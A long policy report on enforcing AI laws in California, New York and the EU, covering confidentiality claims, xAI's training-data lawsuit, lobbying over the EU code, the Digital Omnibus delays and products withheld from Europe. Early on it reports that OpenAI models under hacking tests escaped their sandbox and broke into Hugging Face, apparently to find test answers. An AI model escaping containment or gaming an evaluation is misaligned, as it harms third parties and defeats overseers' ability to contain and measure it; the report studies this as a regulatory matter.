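In September the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time about OpenAI's Astra models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. This dispute should be easier to settle than the first because anyone can check whether the assessments were published, but the two sides could still disagree about whether a few paragraphs in a longer report count as an assessment.

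Attorney General Rob Bonta took OpenAI to court that autumn over a different event. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state, because nobody was killed or injured and the law exempts that kind of safety evaluation from reporting.

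California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public by saying it kept its experiments under strict control. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company would continue to work with the Attorney General.

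The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that OpenAI's testing posed to other people, so it does not depend on what the company had promised in a framework. The claim that OpenAI misled the public can draw on the company's general reassurances as well as its precise commitments. A company that removes the numbers from its safety framework makes a case under SB 53 harder to bring, but it can still face both of these claims.

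## Secrecy: what may be withheld, and from whom

A company can make a precise commitment and still stop outsiders from checking it by claiming that the details are confidential. Some of these claims are sound, but others protect the company from embarrassment or lawsuits. The regulator often has to judge a claim before seeing the information it covers.

### The argument for withholding

A confidentiality claim has three premises: the information is valuable because others don't have it, disclosing it would harm the company or public security, and that harm outweighs the benefits of disclosure. If all three are true, the company should withhold the information. But whether they are true depends partly on who would receive the information, so a claim that justifies withholding it from the public may not justify withholding it from a regulator.

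xAI stated the first premise neatly when it sued California over its training-data law. Datasets, it said, are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). This is plausible for an unusual method of cleaning data. It is much less plausible for a list of websites that every large developer crawls. Sharing information doesn't always destroy its value, either. A company that explains its cleaning method to business partners or officials who must keep it confidential still has a trade secret afterwards.

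The second premise is easiest to defend when the information would go to the public, because publication also informs rivals and thieves. It is harder to defend for companies that build on the model, because they can sign confidentiality agreements. But a popular model may have thousands of business customers, some of which train models of their own, and a leak among so many would be difficult to trace. A regulator doesn't compete with the company and has a legal duty of secrecy, so disclosure to it does harm only if the regulator leaks the information, misuses it or has it stolen.

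Companies may also fear that rights holders will use a list of training sources to sue them. But a company can't reasonably justify secrecy by the cost of paying for unlawful copying, because the companies that owed the most would then have the strongest case for secrecy. A company that copied lawfully can more fairly object to the cost of defending itself, but this is still a weak reason to withhold the list from rights holders.

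On the third premise, the public gains from disclosure when customers can compare models or rights holders can find out who used their work. Companies building on a model need to know its limits and known failures, but they seldom need to know how the developer guards its data centres. The regulator usually gains most, because without the underlying records it can't check anything else the company says.

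The EU code's *Model Documentation Form* similarly sorts information by audience, marking each item for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model. Signatories should offer those companies their items without being asked. They should give the AI Office and national authorities theirs only when the AI Office makes a request stating its legal basis and purpose, even though confidentiality claims are usually weakest against the AI Office.

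### A hard case: how a company guards its weights

A full account of how a company protects its model weights would show a regulator whether the defences are adequate and show a thief how to defeat them. Suppose a company's security file contains this invented passage, written in April:

> Eleven engineers can copy the weights from our main storage system. In March, outside testers showed that anyone who stole one of these engineers' laptops could do the same. We will close this gap by June.

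Publishing the passage in April would be reckless. But the company could safely publish that fewer than twenty employees can copy the weights and that an outside firm tests its defences every year. It could tell the regulator in confidence that the March test found a serious weakness, which it will fix by June. The regulator could then demand proof of the fix in June. Only an inspector needs to read the testers' full report, and can do so at the company's offices without taking a copy.

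| Information | Suitable form of disclosure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attacker the company aims to withstand | Publication | It shows the company's ambition but not how to get in |
| Whether outsiders test the defences, and how often | Publication | Readers learn that someone checks, but not what they found |
| Past thefts and weaknesses, after repair | Publication | The route no longer works |
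| Exact number and roles of people who can copy the weights | Confidential filing | The roles could help a thief choose whom to bribe |
| Unrepaired weaknesses, in general terms, with repair dates | Confidential filing | The regulator can follow up without holding the technical details |
| Full test reports and network diagrams | Inspection on site | They amount to instructions for a break-in |
| The weights and the keys that unlock them | Supervised access, with no copies | A copy outside the company is a second thing to steal |

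The right category can change over time. Once the company has closed the gap, it could disclose that the testers found one. If it still refuses a year later, it is probably protecting its reputation.

Details that are harmless on their own can be useful to a thief in combination. A thief could combine the published number of engineers with job advertisements and social media profiles to work out whom to target. This is a good reason to publish ranges and leave out job titles, but not to withhold everything. Cryptographers generally design a cipher assuming that an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Protecting weights depends more on fallible staff and software than a cipher does, so the comparison supports publishing the general design of the defences but not their current faults.

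### Article 78 and its critics

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code and national security interests, among other things. Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers. They must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it once they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings and share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

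These limits partly serve the regulator's own interests. The recital on confidentiality, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 167*, gives the aim as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. Companies will presumably also hand over more information, with less argument, if they expect officials to keep it secret.

Gauci (2025), in *Secrecy Without Oversight*, argues that Article 78 instead favours secrecy, because a company can obstruct a regulator merely by calling something a trade secret, while the regulator must show that it strictly needs the information and may have to go to court to get it. Gauci also objects that the Act does not distinguish between publishing information and giving it to a regulator in confidence.

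The text supports this criticism only in part. Article 78 governs how authorities request and handle secrets, and nothing in it allows a provider to refuse a request because the answer contains a secret. The Act also separates disclosure to the public from disclosure to the authorities, since providers must publish the training-data summary but need to show their technical documentation only to the authorities. Gauci is more persuasive about procedure. Article 78 sets no deadline for justifying a confidentiality claim and no method for settling a dispute, so a provider could spend months arguing that a request goes beyond what is strictly necessary. The AI Office sent its first formal requests only in August 2026, so it is too early to know whether providers will try this.

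The most useful precedent Gauci cites is the EU Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A credit-scoring company had refused to explain the logic of an automated decision, citing commercial secrecy. The Court held that a trade secret does not automatically justify refusal, and that a supervisory authority or court must weigh the competing interests case by case. The ruling concerned data protection law and does not settle what the AI Act requires. Still, it would be strange if a company had a stronger right to secrecy against the AI Office than against a single consumer.

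### Redaction in California and New York

California's SB 53 allows a redaction only if it is "necessary" to protect interests such as trade secrets or cybersecurity, or to comply with other laws (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This test covers the first two premises of the confidentiality argument but not the third, so a developer may redact a genuine trade secret even if the public needs the information far more than the company needs to hide it.

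SB 53 has no routine equivalent of the confidential filing in the example. A developer can redact text without an official's approval and doesn't have to file the full version with the state. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, presumably so that the Attorney General can obtain it in an investigation. A passage about protecting weights will therefore usually be either on the company's website or only in its own files.

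New York's original RAISE Act would have let the public see a redacted safety protocol and the Attorney General read the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act has California's redaction rule instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

Under the EU code, the AI Office receives signatories' complete safety frameworks, while the public may get only a summary or nothing. In California, the public can read more of a framework, but nobody in government routinely checks whether the redactions are justified.

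SB 53 provides for confidential reports on the risks of using models internally. The state's Office of Emergency Services must restrict these reports to staff with "a specific need to know", according to AGORA's text of the law. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the office must also publish an annual report with anonymised totals of incidents. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to keep this report vague to prevent readers from guessing which company had which incident.

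### Justifying a claim to the Commission

The EU's most detailed procedure is in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026. Articles 8 and 9 cover the documents in proceedings that could end in a fine. They determine who else may see what the Commission has collected, but give a company no grounds for withholding documents from the Commission.

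Under Article 9, the Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its confidentiality claims for each document or part of one. It can also require a clearly redacted version, with a short description of each redaction that doesn't reveal the secret. If the company fails to comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential, so a company that marks every page "confidential" without giving reasons risks losing protection for its real secrets too.

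Even a well-supported confidentiality claim can fail if the Commission finds an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The Commission must tell the company what it intends to disclose, and the company has a week to object. If the company objects, the Commission can issue a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week after notifying the company of it before disclosing anything.

This answers part of Gauci's criticism, because the company must support its claim and the Commission can weigh the harm against the gain. However, Gauci proposed a fixed 30-day limit for justifying a claim, while Article 9 lets the Commission decide whether to set a limit. A busy office with thousands of pages on file might not demand reasons for each redaction. The procedure also doesn't cover the period before proceedings begin, when a provider may still dispute how much the Commission can request.

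Article 8 deals with competitors' secrets. The Commission might, for example, accuse a provider of inadequate cybersecurity, partly because three competitors protect their weights much better. The provider would need the competitors' documents to challenge the comparison, but those documents could also help it copy their methods.

Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider can ask for the documents they mention, with confidential parts redacted. Normally, only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can read the whole file without redactions. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance. These advisers can't be employees of the provider or tell it what they have read, and the Commission can require them to read some or all of the documents at its premises. An adviser who takes a job with the provider or a competitor during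 the investigation or in the following three years must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

Competition authorities and courts have long used similar arrangements, often called confidentiality rings. They disadvantage the accused company because its own engineers, who may be best able to spot an unfair comparison, never see the evidence. The outside advisers have one week to request a less sensitive version for their client, but the Commission may grant this only in exceptional cases where the client could not otherwise defend itself properly. The Commission can also withhold a document from the advisers if disclosure would do too much harm to the company that supplied it.

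The Commission also needs secrecy when it evaluates a model. The provider's systems would normally log every question the evaluators put to the model, and the provider could use the log to learn what they were testing for and adjust the model or its filters before the next round. Article 2(3) therefore allows the Commission to require the provider to stop logging the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation.

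### xAI's case against California

xAI's lawsuit has put the confidentiality argument before American judges. The company, now called SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General on 29 December 2025 over AB 2013, three days before the law took effect. The next day it published a short summary of its training data, which it said revealed no trade secrets. It argues that the law demands more.

xAI's trade-secret claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government from taking private property without compensation. The company argues that if a dataset is valuable because it is secret, a law that forces its owner to describe it publicly destroys that value. According to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company said that AB 2013 "hands competitors a roadmap" to how it develops its models. xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment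 by compelling it to speak, and that terms such as "dataset" are unconstitutionally vague.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continued (PPC Land, 2026). He found that xAI had the right to sue, since the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it, but that its trade-secret claim was too general. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique or unusually large, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way.

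The judge accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but the claim failed at this stage because it lacked detail. Courts can take evidence under seal, so a company can describe its secret to a judge without making it public. If it won't do even that, the judge has little reason to believe the secret exists.

xAI's free-speech claim came closer to succeeding. xAI wanted the court to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would need a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, meaning information that helps customers decide whether to use a product. Under that standard, the state needs a substantial interest and a law no more extensive than necessary. The judge thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this point, but an injunction requires a likelihood of success. xAI also argued that the law was vague,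 but its own complaint used the word "dataset" throughout without apparent difficulty.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the case on 18 November 2026. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. California argues that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, which help people compare systems and judge where their biases might come from. It adds that xAI still hasn't identified a specific trade secret that it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. Both could be right, because a useful hint to a rival need not amount to a trade secret.

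At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The state's answer may matter more than what happens to this one training-data law, because the court's reasoning could affect other cases. The appeal itself concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and the duty to publish remains in force in the meantime.

xAI's two main claims would have very different effects if they succeeded. To win on trade secrets, xAI would have to show what its secrets are, and other disclosure laws would probably survive. The free-speech claim doesn't depend on whether the information is secret or valuable, so if strict scrutiny applied, a company could challenge a disclosure rule without proving any of the three premises. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free-speech ruling could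 endanger SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and that even the intermediate test gives companies a stronger basis for suing than California would like.

For that reason, the case has attracted supporters who care about more than training data. The Knight Institute, which works on free speech, filed an amicus brief (a submission from a non-party) urging a more relaxed test for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. The institute thinks such laws can support the free flow of information (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology and a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups also filed a brief for California.

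Judge Bernal's order distinguished laws that compel a company to address the public from those that require it to report to the government, and put AB 2013 in the first group. If the appeals court keeps that distinction, a ruling for xAI would threaten published frameworks and summaries more than confidential filings. States could still learn about severe risks from those filings, but rights holders and independent researchers would have to rely on what officials chose to tell them.

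### The regulator as a target

Confidential filing depends on the regulator's ability to keep the files secret. The AI Office may hold the complete safety frameworks and model reports of most leading developers, so one successful break-in could expose material from several companies. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, disclosed a cyberattack, and documents about Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID-19 vaccine later appeared online.

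To address the risk of information being stolen from regulators, Article 78 imposes duties of cybersecurity and deletion on them and limits what they can request, which leaves less to steal. Before the Commission appoints outside experts to evaluate a model, it must assess their security arrangements, and it can dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information. How well these rules work will depend on budgets and staff, which they do little to guarantee.

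California reduces the risk of theft by leaving unredacted frameworks with the companies. This leaves no central collection to steal, but nobody routinely checks the redactions. The risk of theft is therefore a better argument for inspecting documents than for withholding them. Gauci proposes secure facilities where technical experts could examine sensitive systems under strict confidentiality, citing financial regulation as a model. An expert could read a network diagram there and report that the defences are weak without the regulator keeping a copy.

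The European Commission's procedure only partly follows this approach. Companies must normally send it documents digitally, which creates copies. It has more choice in model evaluations, where it can request access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model. This access can match or exceed what the provider's employees have. Running tests on the provider's machines would usually be safest, because if the Commission took a copy of the weights, they would be only as secure as the weaker of the two organisations' defences.

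Even if evaluators never receive a copy of the model, there is a risk when the Commission has the provider switch off logging. Companies use logs to notice intruders, so a thief who took over an evaluator's account might be able to copy the weights with fewer traces than usual. Article 2(3) allows logging to be switched off only as far as necessary, so the Commission could have the provider stop recording the evaluators' questions but keep the alarms that detect very large file transfers.

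## Resistance through lobbying, lawsuits and withheld products

A company that resists a rule wants a weaker rule, a later one or none at all, whereas a company that claims confidentiality usually accepts that the rule applies to it and argues about how much it must reveal. Companies that resist can target the rule's text, its effective date, its legality, or the regulator's will to enforce it.

Drafters and legislators can soften a rule or move its dates, and judges can strike it down. A foreign government can't do any of this to EU law, but it can make the consequences of enforcement so serious that officials hesitate to use their powers.

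Most resistance of this kind is lawful. Companies often know better than officials what a rule will cost them, and legislatures would write worse laws without hearing from them. The concern for enforcement is that resistance may limit what the regulator can do afterwards.

### The text: lobbying over the EU code

Kroet reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to write the EU code and that some 1,000 participants could comment. The experts published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Nuria Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) dropped key performance indicators, which are measurable signs of whether a company has kept a commitment. The experts told readers not to expect any in the final version and said that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead.

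A hypothetical indicator might require a signatory to answer 95% of rights holders' complaints within 30 days, whereas a reporting commitment would require it to describe how it handles complaints. The AI Office could check the percentage against the signatory's records, but it would have to argue about whether the description was good enough.

The drafters presented the third draft as clearer and simpler. They had received 336 submissions on the second, so the change alone doesn't show who persuaded them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's investigation with the German group LobbyControl, provides better evidence from interviews and confidential lobbying papers. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, so their conclusions call for some caution, but the investigation includes quotes of specific passages.

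| Subject | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that signatories must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright due diligence | "Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Copyright infringement | A ban on infringing uses of the model | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output |

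Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination in identical wording, which suggests that they coordinated or worked from a common draft. The change closely matches their request, though this doesn't prove that the drafters acted on it. Both companies had also objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof.

The campaigners also complain that model providers had more access to the experts who chaired the drafting than other groups did. The Commission invited providers to separate workshops with these experts, and 15 US companies made up nearly half of the reported guest list. About 350 other organisations could not attend and, according to the campaigners' sources, never received the minutes. In the larger meetings, these organisations submitted written questions in advance, other participants voted on the questions, and officials normally considered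 the ten most popular. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The companies thought they were the ones at a disadvantage. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that "other stakeholders" heavily outweighed model developers. A lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, described the working groups as "led by members of civil society". Developers were outnumbered in the large meetings, but that matters little if participants can't speak there, and the workshops gave developers a chance for discussion that nobody else had.

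The workshops were defensible, since the drafters needed to know whether the companies could carry out the measures. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Withholding the minutes is harder to defend. In June 2025, the Tech Policy Press article *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argued that the Commission was again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

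The Commission also hired three consultancies to support the drafting. One of them, Wavestone, was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award while it worked on the code. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the two campaign groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the groups that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The consultancies mostly organised meetings, but insiders said they also reviewed or summarised written comments, the main channel for everyone outside the workshops.

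Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. It later refused to sign the final text, even though the concessions had softened it.

### The date: calls for a pause and the Digital Omnibus

The "Stop the Clock" letter, which Meta cited when it refused to sign the code, asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) reports that by early July 2025 the letter was supported by 46 executives from companies including Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral. They wanted the pause to cover general-purpose models and high-risk systems, the Act's category for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing. RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to 'stop the clock' on AI Act* reports that they wanted the pause to allow "reasonable implementation by companies" and further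 simplification of the rules.

The companies that asked for a pause had a fair complaint about timing, because the duties for general-purpose models were a month away and the Commission had not yet published the code that would explain how to meet them. Mistral asked for the pause and then signed the code within weeks, another example of one company responding in several ways.

Alphabet, Meta and some EU countries also wanted a delay, according to Citizen Digital's *EU sticks with timeline for Artificial Intelligence rules*. The European Commission refused, and its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said there would be "no pause" because the law set the deadlines.

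Four months later the Commission proposed changing the law. The resulting amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline. The dates below come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) and *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a comparison of the old and new timetables by the law firm Cooley.

| Rule | Old date | New date |
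|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
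| The Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |

The companies that train the largest models therefore gained almost nothing for their models from the Omnibus. It also expanded the AI Office's role, giving it sole charge of supervising most AI systems that run on their maker's own model, including many chatbots. National authorities still supervise such systems in some sectors, including policing and finance.

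The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have argued that the EU's wider omnibus plans, which also cover data protection, largely result from lobbying by large technology companies. The regulation instead attributes the AI delays to late technical standards for high-risk systems and delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise those systems.

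The pattern of delays fits the official reason, late standards, fairly well. Companies had asked for a pause on both sets of duties, but legislators postponed only the set that still lacked standards, not the one that already had a finished code. If lobbying by the largest model developers had been decisive, legislators would probably have done the opposite. Lobbying may still have made them readier to accept late standards as a reason for delay instead of pressing for the standards to be finished sooner.

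The Omnibus probably won't end the pressure from companies. Raposo (2026), a legal scholar, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the EU has only postponed the problem, and companies have good reason to ask for another delay before December 2027.

### Legality: the courts and federal law

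xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law is the clearest attack on a rule's legality. It asks for no change to the wording or the date, because a successful constitutional claim would make both irrelevant. So far the suit has not bought xAI any legal relief.

Companies that dislike several state laws can also ask Congress for a federal law that overrides them. California, New York and Illinois will defer to a federal rule only on their own terms, but Congress could override their laws without meeting those terms.

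Developers might favor a single federal law because they want one set of deadlines or because they hope for weaker duties. Legislators may find these motives hard to tell apart, since both would lead developers to call for uniformity. Writing such a law would also reopen arguments that the states have settled. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills with rules abroad by the think tank CSIS, suggests that governments are converging on a broad approach to the most advanced models. But they still disagree about definitions and scope, and such details have often held up legislation.

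### The regulator's will: pressure from Washington

The US government began pressing the EU over its technology rules early in 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance attacked EU regulation as "excessive". The same month, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, an executive order threatened tariffs on governments that tax or fine large US technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission, calling the draft code too burdensome and pushing for a pause in the AI Act.

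A tariff threat makes the AI Act riskier to enforce without changing its text. The Commission would have to consider that a fine on one American AI company might lead to tariffs on European carmakers, which had nothing to do with the case. Officials can also give in to such a threat quietly, by asking for more information or setting a later deadline.

The campaigners say technology companies have "weaponised" the US government. Their evidence shows that the companies and the government made similar arguments, but not that any company asked for the letter or the tariff threat. The government may have had its own reasons, such as protecting American exports.

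The Commission has continued to act against American companies. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The investigation, which concerns X's AI tool, Grok, began after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform. In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, acknowledged Washington's opposition to international AI rules but said the EU would keep enforcing its own, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

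The pressure also depends on American politics. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU renewed its push for a global agreement on AI after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, hoping that a weakened President Trump would be easier to persuade.

The threats may still have had an effect. Officials take much less political risk by opening an investigation than by ending it with a large fine, and outsiders can't count the cases that officials decided not to open.

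### Models kept out of the EU

A company can also keep its product out of the EU. A provider that never places a model on the EU market has no duties under the AI Act, so, unlike with the other tactics, it has nothing to disobey or overturn. Withholding a product counts as avoidance on the scale of six responses, but it becomes a form of resistance when the company announces it in the hope of changing the rules.

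In the best-known case, Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which handles images, audio and video as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation too unpredictable. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* points out that European companies would be unable to use the model despite its open licence. AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) describes the decision as a delay.

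Other companies have also held products back. Google launched its AI-written search summaries in the US in May 2024 but not at first in Europe. According to the think tank CEPA, many European policymakers suspected American companies of slowing launches to make a political point, while the companies said they were only being prudent.

Meta's statement did not name a law, and commentators have linked its decision to different ones. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman et al., 2026) links it to a policy environment shaped by the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), which compared several delayed products, associated Meta's with data protection law, OpenAI's with the AI Act and Apple's with the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. It also notes that Meta did not test facial recognition for verifying users' identity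 in the EU, the UK, Texas or Illinois, where the company was still talking to regulators. The exclusion of Texas and Illinois suggests that Meta was not just trying to embarrass the EU.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the most systematic evidence. It covers 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were higher, at about 26% and 15%.

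GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason in each of the 68 cases it found. It tentatively attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially rules on training with personal data. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay, but the Act's duties for these models applied for only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

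These judgements rely partly on companies' public statements, and companies that want weaker rules have a motive to blame regulation. Comparing the EU with the UK helps, because the two have similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU's higher rate probably reflects more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

Arnal (2025) makes a similar point about data protection in *AI at Risk in the EU*. She argues that companies halt products because national authorities interpret the law in contradictory ways, and that the law itself is not the problem. Her employer, CEPS, is one of the three consultancies on the EU code and has Google and Meta among its paying members, but GovAI's comparison points to the same conclusion. The argument applies less to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, since the AI Office alone supervises them for the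 whole EU.

Delays have become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market, but they restricted a few models, such as Claude Mythos, to selected organisations. US export controls also led Anthropic to pull both Mythos and the widely available Fable. GovAI suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access to the most advanced models more than regulation does.

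### When a threat to leave is credible

A company's threat to withhold a model from the EU is credible if complying with EU rules would cost more than the profit it would lose from EU customers. This comparison should include only costs the company would avoid by withholding the model. A developer that also sells in California, for example, must write a safety framework anyway.

In this invented example, two companies face the same rules. One sells subscriptions to its model. The other gives away its model's weights and earns a little from related services.

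| Per year | Company that sells access | Company that gives weights away |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from the model in the EU | €600 million | €4 million |
| Cost of complying with EU rules | €40 million | €40 million |
| Part of that cost it would bear anyway | €30 million | €30 million |
| Saving if it stays out | €10 million | €10 million |
| Net result of staying out | Loses €590 million | Gains €6 million |

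If a company would lose more by withholding a product than by complying, its threat to withhold is a bluff, unless it fears something besides compliance. The threat is believable from a company that would lose little by withholding, even if its compliance costs are no higher. This may partly explain why Meta has withheld more than its rivals. Meta gave away its Llama models and earned most of its money from advertising, so keeping one of them out of the EU probably cost it little in the short term.

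Even a delay is expensive for a company that sells access. Developers could build on Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from the start, but it reached the EU as a web application 71 days late, while it ranked as the most capable model. A delay of that length would cost the first company about €117 million if it never recovered the lost profit, almost twelve times what it saves in a year by not complying. A company that delays despite such a loss is more likely to be worried about something bigger than paperwork, or not to be ready.

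Legal risk could be the bigger worry. Suppose the first company thinks a full training-data summary would help rights holders win large damages in American courts. If its lawyers put the expected loss above €590 million a year, leaving starts to make sense. But it would be cheaper to stay and publish a summary without the list of domains, as the large providers have done while keeping their European customers. Because companies have this option, a threat to leave becomes more credible only when the regulator stops accepting incomplete compliance.

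Competition further weakens a provider's threat to leave Europe. If one provider leaves, its customers can switch to a rival within days and may not return. If all the leading providers threatened to leave together, Europe would have much more to lose, but each provider would be tempted to stay and take the others' customers.

### The case for resisting

Some of the companies' objections are good enough that a regulator should want to hear them, even from companies with an obvious interest.

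The most serious concern is that the regulator may be going beyond the law. The lobbying paper in the German register called the draft code's rules "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous". Appointed experts wrote the code, rather than the elected legislators who passed the AI Act. If the AI Office measures every company against the code, its extra requirements will affect companies that never agreed to them, even though no legislature chose to impose them.

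Formally, the code is voluntary. The Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and it removed the Commission's power to approve them by a formal implementing act. But the code is voluntary in practice only if the AI Office accepts other ways of complying. Meta's case will be a useful test of this, because a company that protects people equally well by other means should not be treated worse merely because its documents look different.

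Companies also complain that they must meet the same duty under several laws, and the EU has already partly addressed this complaint. Under the original Act, AI in machinery could have been subject to both the Act and the EU's machinery law, but the Omnibus now leaves it mostly to the machinery law. The Omnibus also calls for authorities to take account of fines already imposed for the same conduct under other laws. A frontier developer still has to track different incident deadlines in the EU, California and New York, but it can run an evaluation once and report the result in all three. This duplication is a good reason to adopt common forms and deadlines, but a much weaker reason to drop the duties.

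Small firms bear a heavier burden, and some evidence shows how they struggle. Tao and colleagues examined 12 online tools that claim to tell businesses what the AI Act requires of them. They tested eight of the tools on six invented AI systems, including a program for screening job applicants and a spam filter, and collected 48 reports. The reports often failed to establish the user's role under the Act, and their advice tended to repeat the law without explaining what to do. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these tools could create a false sense of compliance. If a firm has no cheap way to find out which duties it has, it must spend money before it can begin to comply.

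But this argument barely supports the case of the companies that make it most loudly. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz are large, and most small firms already fall outside the heaviest duties that the EU and California place on model developers. Lawmakers can help small firms with exemptions and clearer guidance without pausing the rules for large companies such as Google. The Omnibus, for example, extends some relief to medium-sized companies.

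The compelled-speech objection, which xAI has raised in court, doesn't depend on the cost of compliance. A state that can make a company publish its views on a disputed question has considerable power, which it might use for purposes other than safety. The objection is stronger against laws that require opinions than against laws that require facts about a product. Lawmakers could address much of it by requiring confidential reports to a regulator instead of publication.

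### What resistance did to enforcement

The changes to the code have affected the AI Office's work most directly. The Office now enforces a text without performance indicators, so it has to judge whether a company's "reasonable efforts" were reasonable. This makes it easier for the company to contest that judgment and increases what the Office has to prove. The change is documented, but the companies' role in it is an inference from the lobbying papers.

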